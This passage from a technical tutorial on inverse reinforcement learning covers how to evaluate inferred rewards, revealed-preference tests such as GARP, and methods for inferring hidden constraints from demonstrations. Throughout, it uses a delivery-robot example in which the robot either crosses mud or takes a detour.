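If the robot always chooses optimally, the two crossings imply a mud cost between 2 and 4, as the inequalities did. Under the Boltzmann model, costs outside this range are still possible. The joint probability of the crossings is highest at a cost of 3, where it is 0.534, and falls to 0.440 at 2 or 4 and 0.256 at 1 or 5. One crossing of each yard is strong evidence against a cost of 10, but not against a cost of 5.

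### Scores for repeated demonstrations

When the robot crosses the same yard many times, the learner can compare frequencies. One way is to compare feature counts. With $\bar f_D$ for the average counts in the demonstrations, the gap is

$$\Delta = \bar f_D - \mathbb{E}_{\hat w}[f(\tau)]$$

where the second term is the average that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the inferred weights would produce. Suppose the robot takes the detour on seven of ten crossings of yard A, so that it averages 5.4 steps and 0.3 mud patches. $R_3$ predicts 5.46 steps and 0.27 patches, while $R_{10}$ predicts almost exactly 6 steps and none. The gap is useful while the learner is still adjusting the weights, because in Ziebart and colleagues' model it gives the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest, and it closes at the best fit. Here it closes at a mud cost of 2.85. The weakness of this score is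 that it covers only the listed features. A robot that always passes to the left of the mud, when the right side is just as short, leaves no gap at all.

A divergence compares the predicted and observed trajectories themselves. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p_{\text{obs}} \,\|\, p_{\hat R}) = \sum_{\tau} p_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{obs}}(\tau)}{p_{\hat R}(\tau)}$$

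The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the demonstrator often does something that the inferred reward makes very unlikely. If 73 of 100 crossings of yard A are detours, the divergence is almost zero for $R_3$ and 1.58 for $R_{10}$, because under $R_{10}$ a robot would drive through the mud about once in 3,000 crossings, compared with the 27 in 100 observed. This score would also detect the robot's habit of passing on the left, but it needs a lot of data. On a large map most trajectories occur once or never, so the learner has to use summaries such as how often the demonstrator visits each state. Some methods for inferring hidden constraints use a threshold on this divergence to decide when to stop adding constraints.

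A posterior predictive check tests whether the real data would look unusual among data simulated from the fitted model. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes the steps. The learner draws many rewards from its posterior (the probability distribution over rewards given the data), simulates a demonstrator for each, and compares the simulated records with the real ones. The comparison can use any statistic, including ones not used in the fitting.

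*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) gives a rule for judging such a check. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and simulated a dataset from each, with as many participants and trials as the real one. They then compared how often participants chose to work, how often they switched, and their mean payoff. A statistic passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages lay within 0.05 of the observed average, failed if fewer than 2.5% did, and was otherwise undecided. The fixed margin matters because with enough data even a trivial discrepancy becomes statistically significant.

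*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a check can fail either because the inference was inaccurate or because the simulator cannot produce the observed data, and that the failure does not show which. Suppose the robot takes the detour on all 50 crossings of yard A. A simulated robot with $R_3$ and $\beta = 1$ drives through the mud on about 13 of them, and would take the detour every time in only one in six million simulations of 50 crossings. The check fails even though the mud cost is right, because the real robot chooses more consistently than $\beta = 1$ allows. With $\beta = 5$, the same reward produces 50 detours in 71% of simulations. But $R_{10}$ with $\beta = 1$ does so in 98%, so the learner could just as well attribute the robot's consistency to a higher mud cost.

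Yard A alone cannot separate these explanations, because the mud cost and $\beta$ affect the probabilities only through the product $\beta(c-2)$. Yard B supplies a second equation:

$$\log\frac{P_A(\text{detour})}{P_A(\text{direct})} = \beta(c-2), \qquad \log\frac{P_B(\text{direct})}{P_B(\text{detour})} = \beta(4-c)$$

The two logarithms sum to $2\beta$. If the robot makes the more common choice 73% of the time in each yard, both logarithms are about 1, which gives $\beta = 1$ and $c = 3$. This works only if the robot is equally consistent in both yards and its choices vary somewhat. If its choice never varies in either yard, we can infer only that $\beta$ is large and that the mud cost is between 2 and 4.

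Passing is weaker evidence than failing, whichever statistic the learner uses. *Simulation-Based Inference* notes that a posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting estimate may pass perfectly. A learner that wrongly puts all its probability on a mud penalty of exactly 3 could therefore pass as easily as one that spreads its probability over a range.

### When absence is evidence

So far the scores have concerned what the demonstrator did. The learner can also ask about places the demonstrator never went. If the inferred reward implies that a share $p$ of trajectories should pass through some state, and the demonstrations are independent, then $n$ demonstrations all miss that state with probability

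$$(1-p)^n$$

If a state should appear on 5% of trajectories, the probability that no demonstration includes it is 0.36 with 20 demonstrations and 0.006 with 100. Its absence therefore means very little in the smaller set but needs an explanation in the larger one.

The same absence can be evidence against one reward and not another. Under $R_3$, the direct path in yard A should appear on 27% of crossings, so the probability of ten crossings without it is 0.04. Under $R_{10}$, the path should be so rare that its absence from ten crossings, or even a hundred, is unsurprising. When an inferred reward already gives a trajectory a very low score, the learner gains almost nothing by noticing that the demonstrator avoided it.

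A learner that checks every state on a large map will find some missing from the demonstrations by chance. If 200 states should each appear on 5% of trajectories, then about one of them ($200 \times 0.006 = 1.2$) will be missing from 100 demonstrations even when the reward is exactly right, and the learner would be wrong to mark it as forbidden. The standard precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 200 states below 5%, each check needs a threshold of 0.00025, which a state meets only if it is missing from all of at least 162 demonstrations. The learner can also use half of the data to pick out suspicious states and test only those on the other half, which leaves far fewer checks to correct for.

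A similar calculation applies to ties. If two routes earn the same reward, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes the same choice ten times in a row with probability $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.002. Ten identical choices therefore suggest that something distinguishes the routes. The inferred goal may be missing a feature, or the robot's planner may use a fixed tie-breaking rule, which would violate the calculation's assumption that each choice is independent.

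### Whether any reward explains the behaviour

If a reward fails all these tests, it may be a poor guess about a demonstrator that does have a goal, or no reward may explain the behaviour. Economists developed a test for the second possibility to study shoppers. Suppose a shopper buys tea and coffee in two different weeks.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
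|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the shopper chose the week 1 basket but could have afforded the week 2 basket with money to spare. In week 2 the shopper chose the week 2 basket, though buying the week 1 basket would have left money to spare. No stable preference in which more is better can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of preference, whether they involve two purchases or many.

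Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it, utility being the economists' word for the quantity a shopper maximises. It also turns the question into one that a computer can settle quickly. With $p_k$ for the prices and $x_k$ for the basket at purchase $k$, a utility function exists if and only if there are numbers $u_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that

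$$u_s \le u_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k) \quad \text{for all } k, s$$

Here $u_k$ is the utility of basket $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the value of an extra unit of money at the time. For the two weeks above, the inequalities require $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so no solution exists.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) brought this test to inverse reinforcement learning. A drone manoeuvres in front of an unfamiliar radar and records how the radar adjusts. The manoeuvres correspond to prices and the radar's responses to baskets, and the test determines whether the radar is maximising anything. Measurement noise alone can break an inequality, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) adds a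 statistical version. It finds the smallest allowance that makes all the inequalities solvable and compares it with the allowances that simulated noise would require. An analyst who knows how the noise is distributed can then limit the probability of rejecting a genuine maximiser to, say, 5%.

Suppose a robot drives through the mud in yard A to save two steps, then takes a detour of four extra steps to avoid the mud in yard B. If the robot is optimal and dislikes extra steps, no penalty for mud explains both choices. The dislike of extra steps is necessary here, because a robot that enjoyed each step could have made both choices. Afriat's theorem relies on a similar condition, that more of any good is better. Krishnamurthy notes that this condition excludes the constant utility, which corresponds to the zero reward.

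Without conditions of this kind the question is empty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under the Boltzmann model one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly, provided every action has some chance of occurring. If the robot takes the detour on 73% of crossings of yard A, the formula gives −0.31 for setting off on the detour, −1.31 for setting off towards the mud, and zero for every later move. The same numbers also predict the detour on 73% of crossings of yard B, where the robot takes it on only 27%. Asking whether any reward explains the behaviour is a meaningful test only if the reward has to use a fixed list of features with the same weights in every yard. Unrecorded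 features weaken this test. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) cites a result of the economist Hal Varian that if all the prices of even one good are missing, some set of values for them will always make the purchases pass the revealed preference test.

### How easily random behaviour passes

A demonstrator can also pass because the test was undemanding. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, describe this problem in economics, where a pass may support the theory or may only show that almost any behaviour would pass. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects behaviour that it should reject. Revealed-preference tests can have very little power, because two purchases can contradict each other only if each basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other.

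The usual measure of power, which Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, is how often purely random choices would fail the test. A robot that flips a coin in each of the two yards has four equally likely patterns of behaviour, and no mud cost can explain one of them, direct in yard A and detour in yard B. The coin-flipper therefore passes 75% of the time. If there are $n$ yards, each with one mud patch and a detour of a different length, an optimal robot accepts every detour up to some length and rejects any longer ones. That permits $n+1$ patterns out of $2^n$. With ten yards the coin-flipper passes about 1% of the time, so a pass is stronger evidence for the goal than it is with two yards.

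Published tests vary just as widely in how often random choices pass them. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experimental study of whether people make decisions jointly or one at a time, reports that random choices would pass one of its tests 42.7% of the time. Random choices would pass each test in another group between 6% and 9% of the time, but would pass all of them together only 0.05% of the time. Allowing two errors raised that 0.05% to 1.4%. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) kept Hungary's recorded consumption and replaced the prices with random ones. GARP often still held, so for these data a pass was no evidence that prices had influenced consumption. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that each shopper in supermarket records faces a different set of budgets, so the same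 test can have more power for some people than for others.

Random choice is a crude benchmark because people rarely shop at random. An alternative is to draw from choices that the subjects actually made. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early application to a language model, used both benchmarks. When the researchers reshuffled people's own choices, the results failed the test at least 95% of the time in all four kinds of decision. GPT's reshuffled choices failed only 8% to 26% of the time. The paper concludes that its budgets can detect irrationality and that GPT is highly rational. By the reshuffling benchmark, though, GPT's pass is much weaker evidence than a person's, because most reshuffled combinations of its choices also passed.

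Crawford and De Rock recommend a correction by the economist Reinhard Selten. It takes the pass rate $r$ and subtracts the share $a$ of all possible behaviour that the theory permits:

$$\text{predictive success} = r - a$$

A robot that passes in two yards scores $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, and one that passes in ten scores 0.99. The same correction is useful for a single inferred reward. A report that the reward explains 95% of choices should also include the percentage it would have explained if the demonstrator had moved at random.

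Failures also vary in degree, and one mistake should not disqualify a long record. Krishnamurthy lists several measures of how close a failing dataset comes to passing, such as the largest share of its choices that are consistent with one another. Afriat proposed another measure, the share of the budget that the shopper appears to waste. The tea and coffee buyer wastes 20%, since each basket cost 10 when the other was available for 8.

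### Scoring differences and predictions

All the scores so far measure agreement with recorded behaviour, which is a poor guide to new conditions. *GIFT* (2026), on robots that learn from people, warns that a reward that fits the recorded behaviour may assign arbitrary values in scenes with new objects. Recent work therefore uses other measures.

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, study a group of learning agents whose payoffs come from a hidden rule, and try to recover the rule from the agents' actions. They observe that a method may fit the actions well and still get the incentives wrong, so they score the incentives separately. Under the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities determine payoffs only up to an added constant, but they do determine the differences:

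$$u(a) - u(a') = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log P(a) - \log P(a')\big)$$

An and Du therefore measure the average squared error in these differences. In yard A, the detour is truly worth 1 more than the direct path, but under $R_{10}$ it is worth 8 more, so the squared error is 49. This shows that $R_{10}$ is wrong even in the yard where a single detour seemed to support it. The calculation uses the true payoffs, which are available only in simulations. Where they are unknown, the learner needs the value of $\beta$ and enough repeated choices to estimate the probabilities.

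An and Du's other measure tests counterfactual predictions. They change how the agents learn, simulate new behaviour under both the true and the inferred rule, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of behaviour. In games with 40 to 300 agents, the error in payoff differences became very small at every size, but the counterfactual divergence grew with the number of agents. When An and Du deliberately gave their method a wrong model of how the agents learn, it predicted counterfactual behaviour poorly in every environment where they tried this. A method can therefore infer nearly the right incentives and still predict badly, either because the system is large or because its model of the demonstrator is wrong.

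With a real demonstrator, the learner has to predict the path before seeing it. It could infer a reward in yard A, predict the robot's path in yard B, and then score the prediction by the likelihood it assigned to the path the robot took. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) reports a comparable trial on a robot whose desired costs the researchers knew. They moved the goal and the obstacles so that the robot had to pass between the obstacles. With the learned cost function, the robot's performance stayed close to optimal, so the function did well on regret, but it did worse on path prediction because the robot moved differently from one with the desired costs. Regret is the more relevant measure if the user wants the task done, and path prediction is more relevant if the user wants to know what the demonstrator would do.

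The distinction also matters when the learner must act on an uncertain reward. Lazzati and Metelli describe a family of methods that minimise expected regret over the rewards the demonstrator might have. Suppose that after yard A the learner considers every mud cost from 2 to 10 equally likely. In yard B the direct path then has an expected regret of 2.25 and the detour only 0.25, so the detour is the safer plan. But a robot whose mud cost is 3 would take the direct path, so the detour is the wrong prediction for that robot.

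Some counterfactual questions have an answer even when the reward does not. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from the fact that, in a given environment, all rewards that produce the same Boltzmann behaviour differ only by a term of the form

$$c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[c(s') \mid s, a\big]$$

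where $c$ can be any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel one another, and only the value at the starting state remains. Every policy that begins there gains or loses the same amount, so the difference in total reward between two policies is the same for all of these rewards. The learner can even use $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, useless as it was for predicting yard B, to estimate how much the demonstrator would have lost by following another policy in the same yard. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for such estimates, which flexible methods of inverse reinforcement learning have generally lacked. The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator really chooses as the Boltzmann model describes, with some chance of taking every action, and if the learner knows the discount factor.

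## When the demonstrator passed up a better trajectory: inferring a hidden constraint

When the inferred reward scores some path above the one the demonstrator took, the learner can either revise the reward or keep it and conclude that a constraint ruled out the better path. A constraint is a state, action or feature that the demonstrator may not use, whatever its reward. If the delivery robot's only goal is to save steps but it takes six where four would do, a learner that keeps the reward concludes that some part of the four-step path is off limits.

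The argument works only if the learner has independent grounds for trusting the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, so methods in this field usually assume that the reward is known. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose task is to reach a target by the shortest path, but harder to justify for a person with mixed motives.

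### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) started from the strictest version of the argument. They assumed that the demonstrator is optimal and obeys every constraint, and that the learner knows the reward of each trajectory, how the system moves, and where each task starts and ends. Any trajectory that has a higher reward than the demonstrated one and meets all the known requirements must then break an unknown one, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

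Chou and colleagues find such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. The sampler starts from one trajectory that is better than the demonstrator's, moves a random distance in a random direction through the space of trajectories without leaving the set of better ones, and repeats. In the long run it covers that set evenly, whereas a planner would return only the best trajectory.

The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Every demonstration $\tau_D$ and every cheaper trajectory $\tau'$ adds a condition:

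$$\sum_{z \in \tau_D} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \tau'} O(z) \ge 1$$

A demonstration shows that every cell it passes through is allowed. A better trajectory that the demonstrator passed up shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden, not which one. If the direct path in yard A crosses three squares that the detour avoids, there are eight ways to mark those squares as allowed or forbidden, and this rules out only the one in which all three are allowed. If a better trajectory differed from the demonstration in a single cell, that cell would have to be the forbidden one. For this reason, Chou and colleagues vary short stretches of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed.

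A solver searches for markings that satisfy all the conditions. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, it sets each cell in turn to allowed and checks whether any marking still satisfies the conditions. If none does, the cell is forbidden in every valid marking.

Chou and colleagues measured how much the better trajectories that a demonstrator passed up help to identify a U-shaped forbidden region on a 5-by-5 grid. The grid has over 33 million possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations alone left 256 of them, and adding the better trajectories left 3. No further task on that grid could have separated these three, because no better trajectory passes through only one of the two squares still in doubt.

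Chou and colleagues prove that if each step covers at most a distance $\Delta x$, the learner can be certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's edge. To prove that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a better trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe, and a trajectory that goes deep into the region passes through other states that might be forbidden. Even parts of the edge can stay uncertain. Along a long straight edge, for example, there may be no shortcut that touches the region at just one point.

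### Ranking the possible constraints

Knowing which constraints are possible does not show which is likeliest. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them with the Boltzmann model. Let $K$ be a set of constraints and $C_K$ the trajectories in the choice set that break none of them. With $\beta$ absorbed into the reward, the model becomes

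$$P(\tau \mid K) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(K)} \;\text{ for } \tau \in C_K, \qquad Z(K) = \sum_{\tau' \in C_K} e^{R(\tau')}$$

and any trajectory outside $C_K$ has probability zero. If $N$ independent demonstrations all respect $K$, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid K) = \frac{1}{Z(K)^N} \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\tau)}$$

The product does not depend on $K$, because the reward is fixed. Constraints can raise the joint probability of the demonstrations only by making $Z(K)$ smaller, and $Z(K)$ shrinks in proportion to the unconstrained model's probability for the trajectories they remove. Forbidding anything that a demonstration used would make the joint probability zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability under the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration.

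The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Predict the demonstrator's behaviour under the known reward and the constraints found so far.
2. Calculate, in one forward pass over the map, what share of the predicted trajectories would use each state, action or feature at least once.
3. Set aside everything that appears in a demonstration, and pick the remaining item with the largest share.
4. Measure how far forbidding that item would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the predictions. If the reduction is no bigger than a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise add the constraint and start again.

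Picking one constraint at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry show that after $i$ rounds the algorithm has removed at least $1 - \big(\tfrac{i-1}{i}\big)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

### Three routes

Suppose three routes cost 4, 5 and 6, and the demonstrator always takes the third. The table gives the predictions for each set of closed routes, and the last column gives their divergence from the demonstrations.

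| Routes forbidden | Cost 4 | Cost 5 | Cost 6 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.41 |
| Cost 4 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Cost 5 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm first forbids the cost-4 route, because this removes the most probability, and then the cost-5 route. Each step lowers the divergence by more than 1, and after both, the demonstrator's choice has a predicted probability of 1.

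Suppose there is also a fourth route, with a cost of 10. If only the two lower-cost routes are forbidden, the model expects the demonstrator to take the fourth on 1.8% of trips. The demonstrator has never taken it, so forbidding it too would improve the fit again. The same is true of any unused route, however bad, so the explanation with the highest likelihood is always that everything the demonstrator did not do was forbidden. This explanation plays the same role in constraint inference as the zero reward does in reward inference.

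Scobee and Sastry describe three ways to avoid it. The learner can choose from a library of plausible constraints, penalise large sets of constraints, or stop when the next constraint would lower the divergence by less than a set threshold. They use the threshold. Forbidding the fourth route would lower the divergence by only 0.018, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves that route open.

The threshold also ignores the number of trips, because the divergence compares only proportions. One trip along the cost-6 route gives the same divergence as a hundred. The algorithm would therefore close both lower-cost routes after a single trip, although an unconstrained demonstrator would take the cost-6 route 9% of the time. A learner with a prior would be slower to decide. If it starts by giving each lower-cost route a 1% chance of being closed, then after one trip the odds are about 880 to 1 in favour of both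 being open over both being closed. After four trips the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of both being closed, and after ten they are about three million to one.

### What the algorithm found

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The simulated demonstrator could move in eight directions from one bottom corner to the other, and its reward was the negative of the distance it covered. The true constraints included forbidden squares, a forbidden direction of movement and a forbidden feature. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm identified constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a demonstrator heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

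They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, and found that a larger share of the inferred constraints were spurious when there were fewer demonstrations or the threshold was lower. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false. A good fit is therefore poor evidence for a constraint when the sample is small, as the single trip along the cost-6 route also suggests.

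The other experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle, rather than assuming it. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, because those were enough to keep the predicted walkers away from the rest. It also marked three empty squares. The algorithm cannot distinguish a square that people happened to avoid from one they could not enter. A lower threshold would have recovered more of the obstacle but might have added more of these errors.

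### Demonstrators that slip, err or break the rule

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to actions with random results by switching to the maximum causal entropy model. They also replace the ban on a state with a limit on risk. The demonstrator may not choose an action whose probability of leading to a forbidden state $x$ exceeds $\psi(x)$:

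$$P(s_{t+1} = x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x)$$

If the robot slips into a flower bed while trying to drive past it, this no longer proves that flower beds are allowed. The inference depends on how much risk of a slip the robot accepted. Estimating $\psi$ from the demonstrations also measures the demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

In one test, a simulated robot moved in a random wrong direction 10% of the time. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm first identified five real constraints, though the improvement in fit shrank after the fourth. The sixth constraint it identified was false and lay at the edge of the area the robot had covered, while real constraints farther out were still undetected.

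Errors of judgement need a different allowance. If a demonstrator's cost $c$ may exceed the lowest achievable cost by up to a fraction $\delta$, Chou and colleagues can be sure that a trajectory is forbidden only if its cost is below $c/(1+\delta)$. In the three-route example, if the demonstrator's cost of 6 may be up to 25% above the lowest achievable, any route with a cost below 4.8 must be forbidden. That includes the cost-4 route, but the demonstrator may have passed up the cost-5 route by mistake. With an allowance of 50%, the limit drops to 4, and the trip no longer shows that either route is forbidden.

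Since a hard cut-off can discard so much, Chou and colleagues also tried a graded one on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. They treated a trajectory as certainly forbidden if its cost was more than 10% lower than the person's, and reduced that probability steadily to zero as the difference in cost shrank. The inferred region had a larger error than in any of their other experiments. They had expected this because the graded rule sometimes mislabels trajectories.

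Scobee and Sastry's model allows for a demonstrator that picks higher-cost routes, but not one that ever breaks the constraint. If one trip in a hundred used the cost-5 route, the algorithm could no longer forbid that route. It would forbid only the cost-4 route and predict the cost-5 route on 73% of trips.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, drop the requirement of perfect obedience. Their examples are rules that people break for a good reason, such as a speed limit in an emergency. Each constraint carries a penalty, and the learner estimates the penalties by subtracting them from the known reward:

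$$R_{\text{constrained}} = R_{\text{known}} - R_{\text{penalty}}$$

In their grids an ordinary step carries a penalty of 4 and a violation a penalty of 50, so breaking a rule is worthwhile if it saves at least 13 steps. Such a "soft constraint" is just a reward weight the learner did not have before. Liu and colleagues use the term differently, for a limit on the average penalty from violations, which still permits an occasional violation with a high penalty.

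*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a Bayesian method that estimates, for each feature, a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint and the size of its penalty. The data are groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, for instance as good, bad and very bad, with a rough statement of how far apart the groups are. In one test, the two true penalties are 10 and 100. Demonstrations that never violate either rule could show that both penalties are large, but little about how much larger one is than the other. The ranking provides this information, but it requires demonstrations that break the rules.

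### From forbidden squares to learned boundaries

A robot arm moves through continuous space, so the learner cannot list every state and forbid them one at a time. It has to learn a boundary between allowed and forbidden states instead. One way is to plan a high-reward trajectory and train a classifier to separate its states from those in the demonstrations. But the planned trajectory may break a constraint at only one point. If the classifier treats every state on that trajectory as forbidden, it will mark large allowed areas as forbidden.

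Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, treat this as a known problem in machine learning. States in the demonstrations are definitely allowed, and states on the planned trajectories have no label. If every allowed state were equally likely to appear in a demonstration, with probability $f$, then

$$P(\text{demonstrated} \mid s) = f \cdot P(\text{allowed} \mid s)$$

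The learner could then train a classifier to recognise demonstrated states, lowering its cut-off from 0.5 to $0.5f$. The assumption is demanding because it requires the demonstrator and the planner to visit the allowed area in much the same way.

The same researchers drop it in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024). Their learner marks an unlabelled state as forbidden only if it lies more than a set distance from every demonstrated state. The choice of distance matters a great deal, because at zero nearly every unseen state becomes forbidden, which brings back the trivial explanation.

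In one test, ten demonstrations showed a simulated robot arm reaching a target among tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was actually forbidden. A policy trained on it broke the true constraint on fewer than 1% of its steps. This is a good result for someone who wants a safe robot, because marking extra space as forbidden does little harm. But the extra space makes the constraint an inaccurate account of what the demonstrator was avoiding.

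The same caution applies to results on real traffic. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) inferred driving constraints from recordings of highway traffic. Their learner labels a planned manoeuvre as forbidden only if a model of human driving also rates it unlikely. A planner that used the learned constraints collided or left the road less than 1% of the time. This shows that the constraints are useful, but they may not be the ones the drivers were following.

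Work since 2025 has kept the basic comparison but changed its inputs. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) sets it up as a repeated game. One part of the learner trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint, and the other revises the constraint to separate that policy's states from the expert's as sharply as possible. *ILCL* (2025) infers rules about order and timing, such as "recharge before entering the yard", which a list of forbidden squares cannot express, and tests the learned rules in new, randomly generated environments. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score each step by both its expected reward and its estimated safety, so the learner doesn't have to reject every promising step that might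 be unsafe.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine two kinds of evidence. One comes from the demonstration itself. If an optimal demonstrator could have earned more by a slight change of course and did not make it, a constraint must be pushing back at that point. Leaving aside the equations of motion, with $c(x) \le 0$ meaning that a point $x$ is allowed, the condition is

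$$\nabla r(x) = \lambda\, \nabla c(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0$$

The pressure $\lambda$ can be positive only where the demonstrator is on the boundary, $c(x) = 0$. For the other kind of evidence, which is counterfactual, the learner fits a model of how the system moves, uses it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher reward, and treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour, without having to run them on a real machine. Earlier methods either explored as they learned, which could break the constraint, or needed a collection of recordings that might include violations.

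In simulated robot control, Zhang and colleagues report safer behaviour from less data than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. But their model of motion is learned only from the demonstrations, so it is least reliable for trajectories that differ from them, as the counterfactual ones do. If the model generates a shortcut that the real robot could not take, the learner will infer that a rule forbids it.

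### A constraint or a missing penalty

In yard A, a robot that may not enter mud and a robot that dislikes mud both take the detour. Liu and colleagues set out the mathematics behind this. A demonstrator that maximises $r$ while keeping a cost $c$ within a limit behaves as if it were maximising

$$r(s,a) - \lambda^* c(s,a)$$

with no limit, for a suitable penalty $\lambda^*$. Within one environment, then, the learner can always restate the constraint as a penalty. The suitable penalty changes with the environment, however. A mud penalty above 2 steps is enough to reproduce the ban in yard A, while yard B requires more than 4.

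The learner can therefore tell them apart by making the detour longer. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the demonstrator chooses between one patch of mud and a dry path that takes some number of extra steps.

| Extra steps on the dry path | Probability of detour, mud cost 3 | Probability of detour, mud cost 10 | Probability of detour, mud forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.998 | 1 |
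| 12 | 0.0001 | 0.119 | 1 |

A robot that takes the twelve-step detour five times in a row almost certainly does not have a mud penalty of 10, because a robot with that penalty would do this in only about one of every 42,000 sets of five trips. Its penalty might be 20. Longer detours can keep raising the minimum penalty we can infer, but no number of them will prove that mud is absolutely forbidden, whereas a single deliberate drive through mud would refute an absolute ban.

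The learner can also remove the dry path. A robot with a finite penalty for mud will then cross it if the delivery is worth enough, whereas a robot banned from mud will stay where it is. Confusing a penalty with a ban does the most damage in this case. Chou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions altogether rather than just be penalized for them.

Varying the task also helps. Chou and colleagues point out that a learner that models a constraint as a penalty cannot distinguish movements that avoided the penalty from movements that simply served the task. They therefore look for a forbidden region that stays the same across tasks with different costs. If a robot avoids the same patch when it is short of time, when it is saving battery and when it is carrying nothing, a ban on the patch is a simpler explanation than three separate penalties. Peng and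 Billard used this stability to learn a constraint from a robot arm that avoided four cups. The arm still avoided the cups when given new starting points and targets.

None of these variations shows what kind of constraint the learner has found. Scobee and Sastry's definition covers anything prohibited or impossible. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Both limits appear in the record as things the car did not do, but a new engine would remove only the acceleration limit. A route the driver had never noticed would be missing from the record in the same way.

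## Mistaken assumptions about the demonstrator's options and competence

A route that the demonstrator never noticed also misleads a learner that revises the reward instead of looking for a constraint, because the learner assumes the demonstrator preferred not to take it. To compare the demonstrated trajectory with any alternative, the learner has to assume which trajectories the demonstrator was choosing among and how well it chooses. The demonstrations often don't establish either, and if an assumption is wrong, more demonstrations may only make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

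### Errors about the choice set

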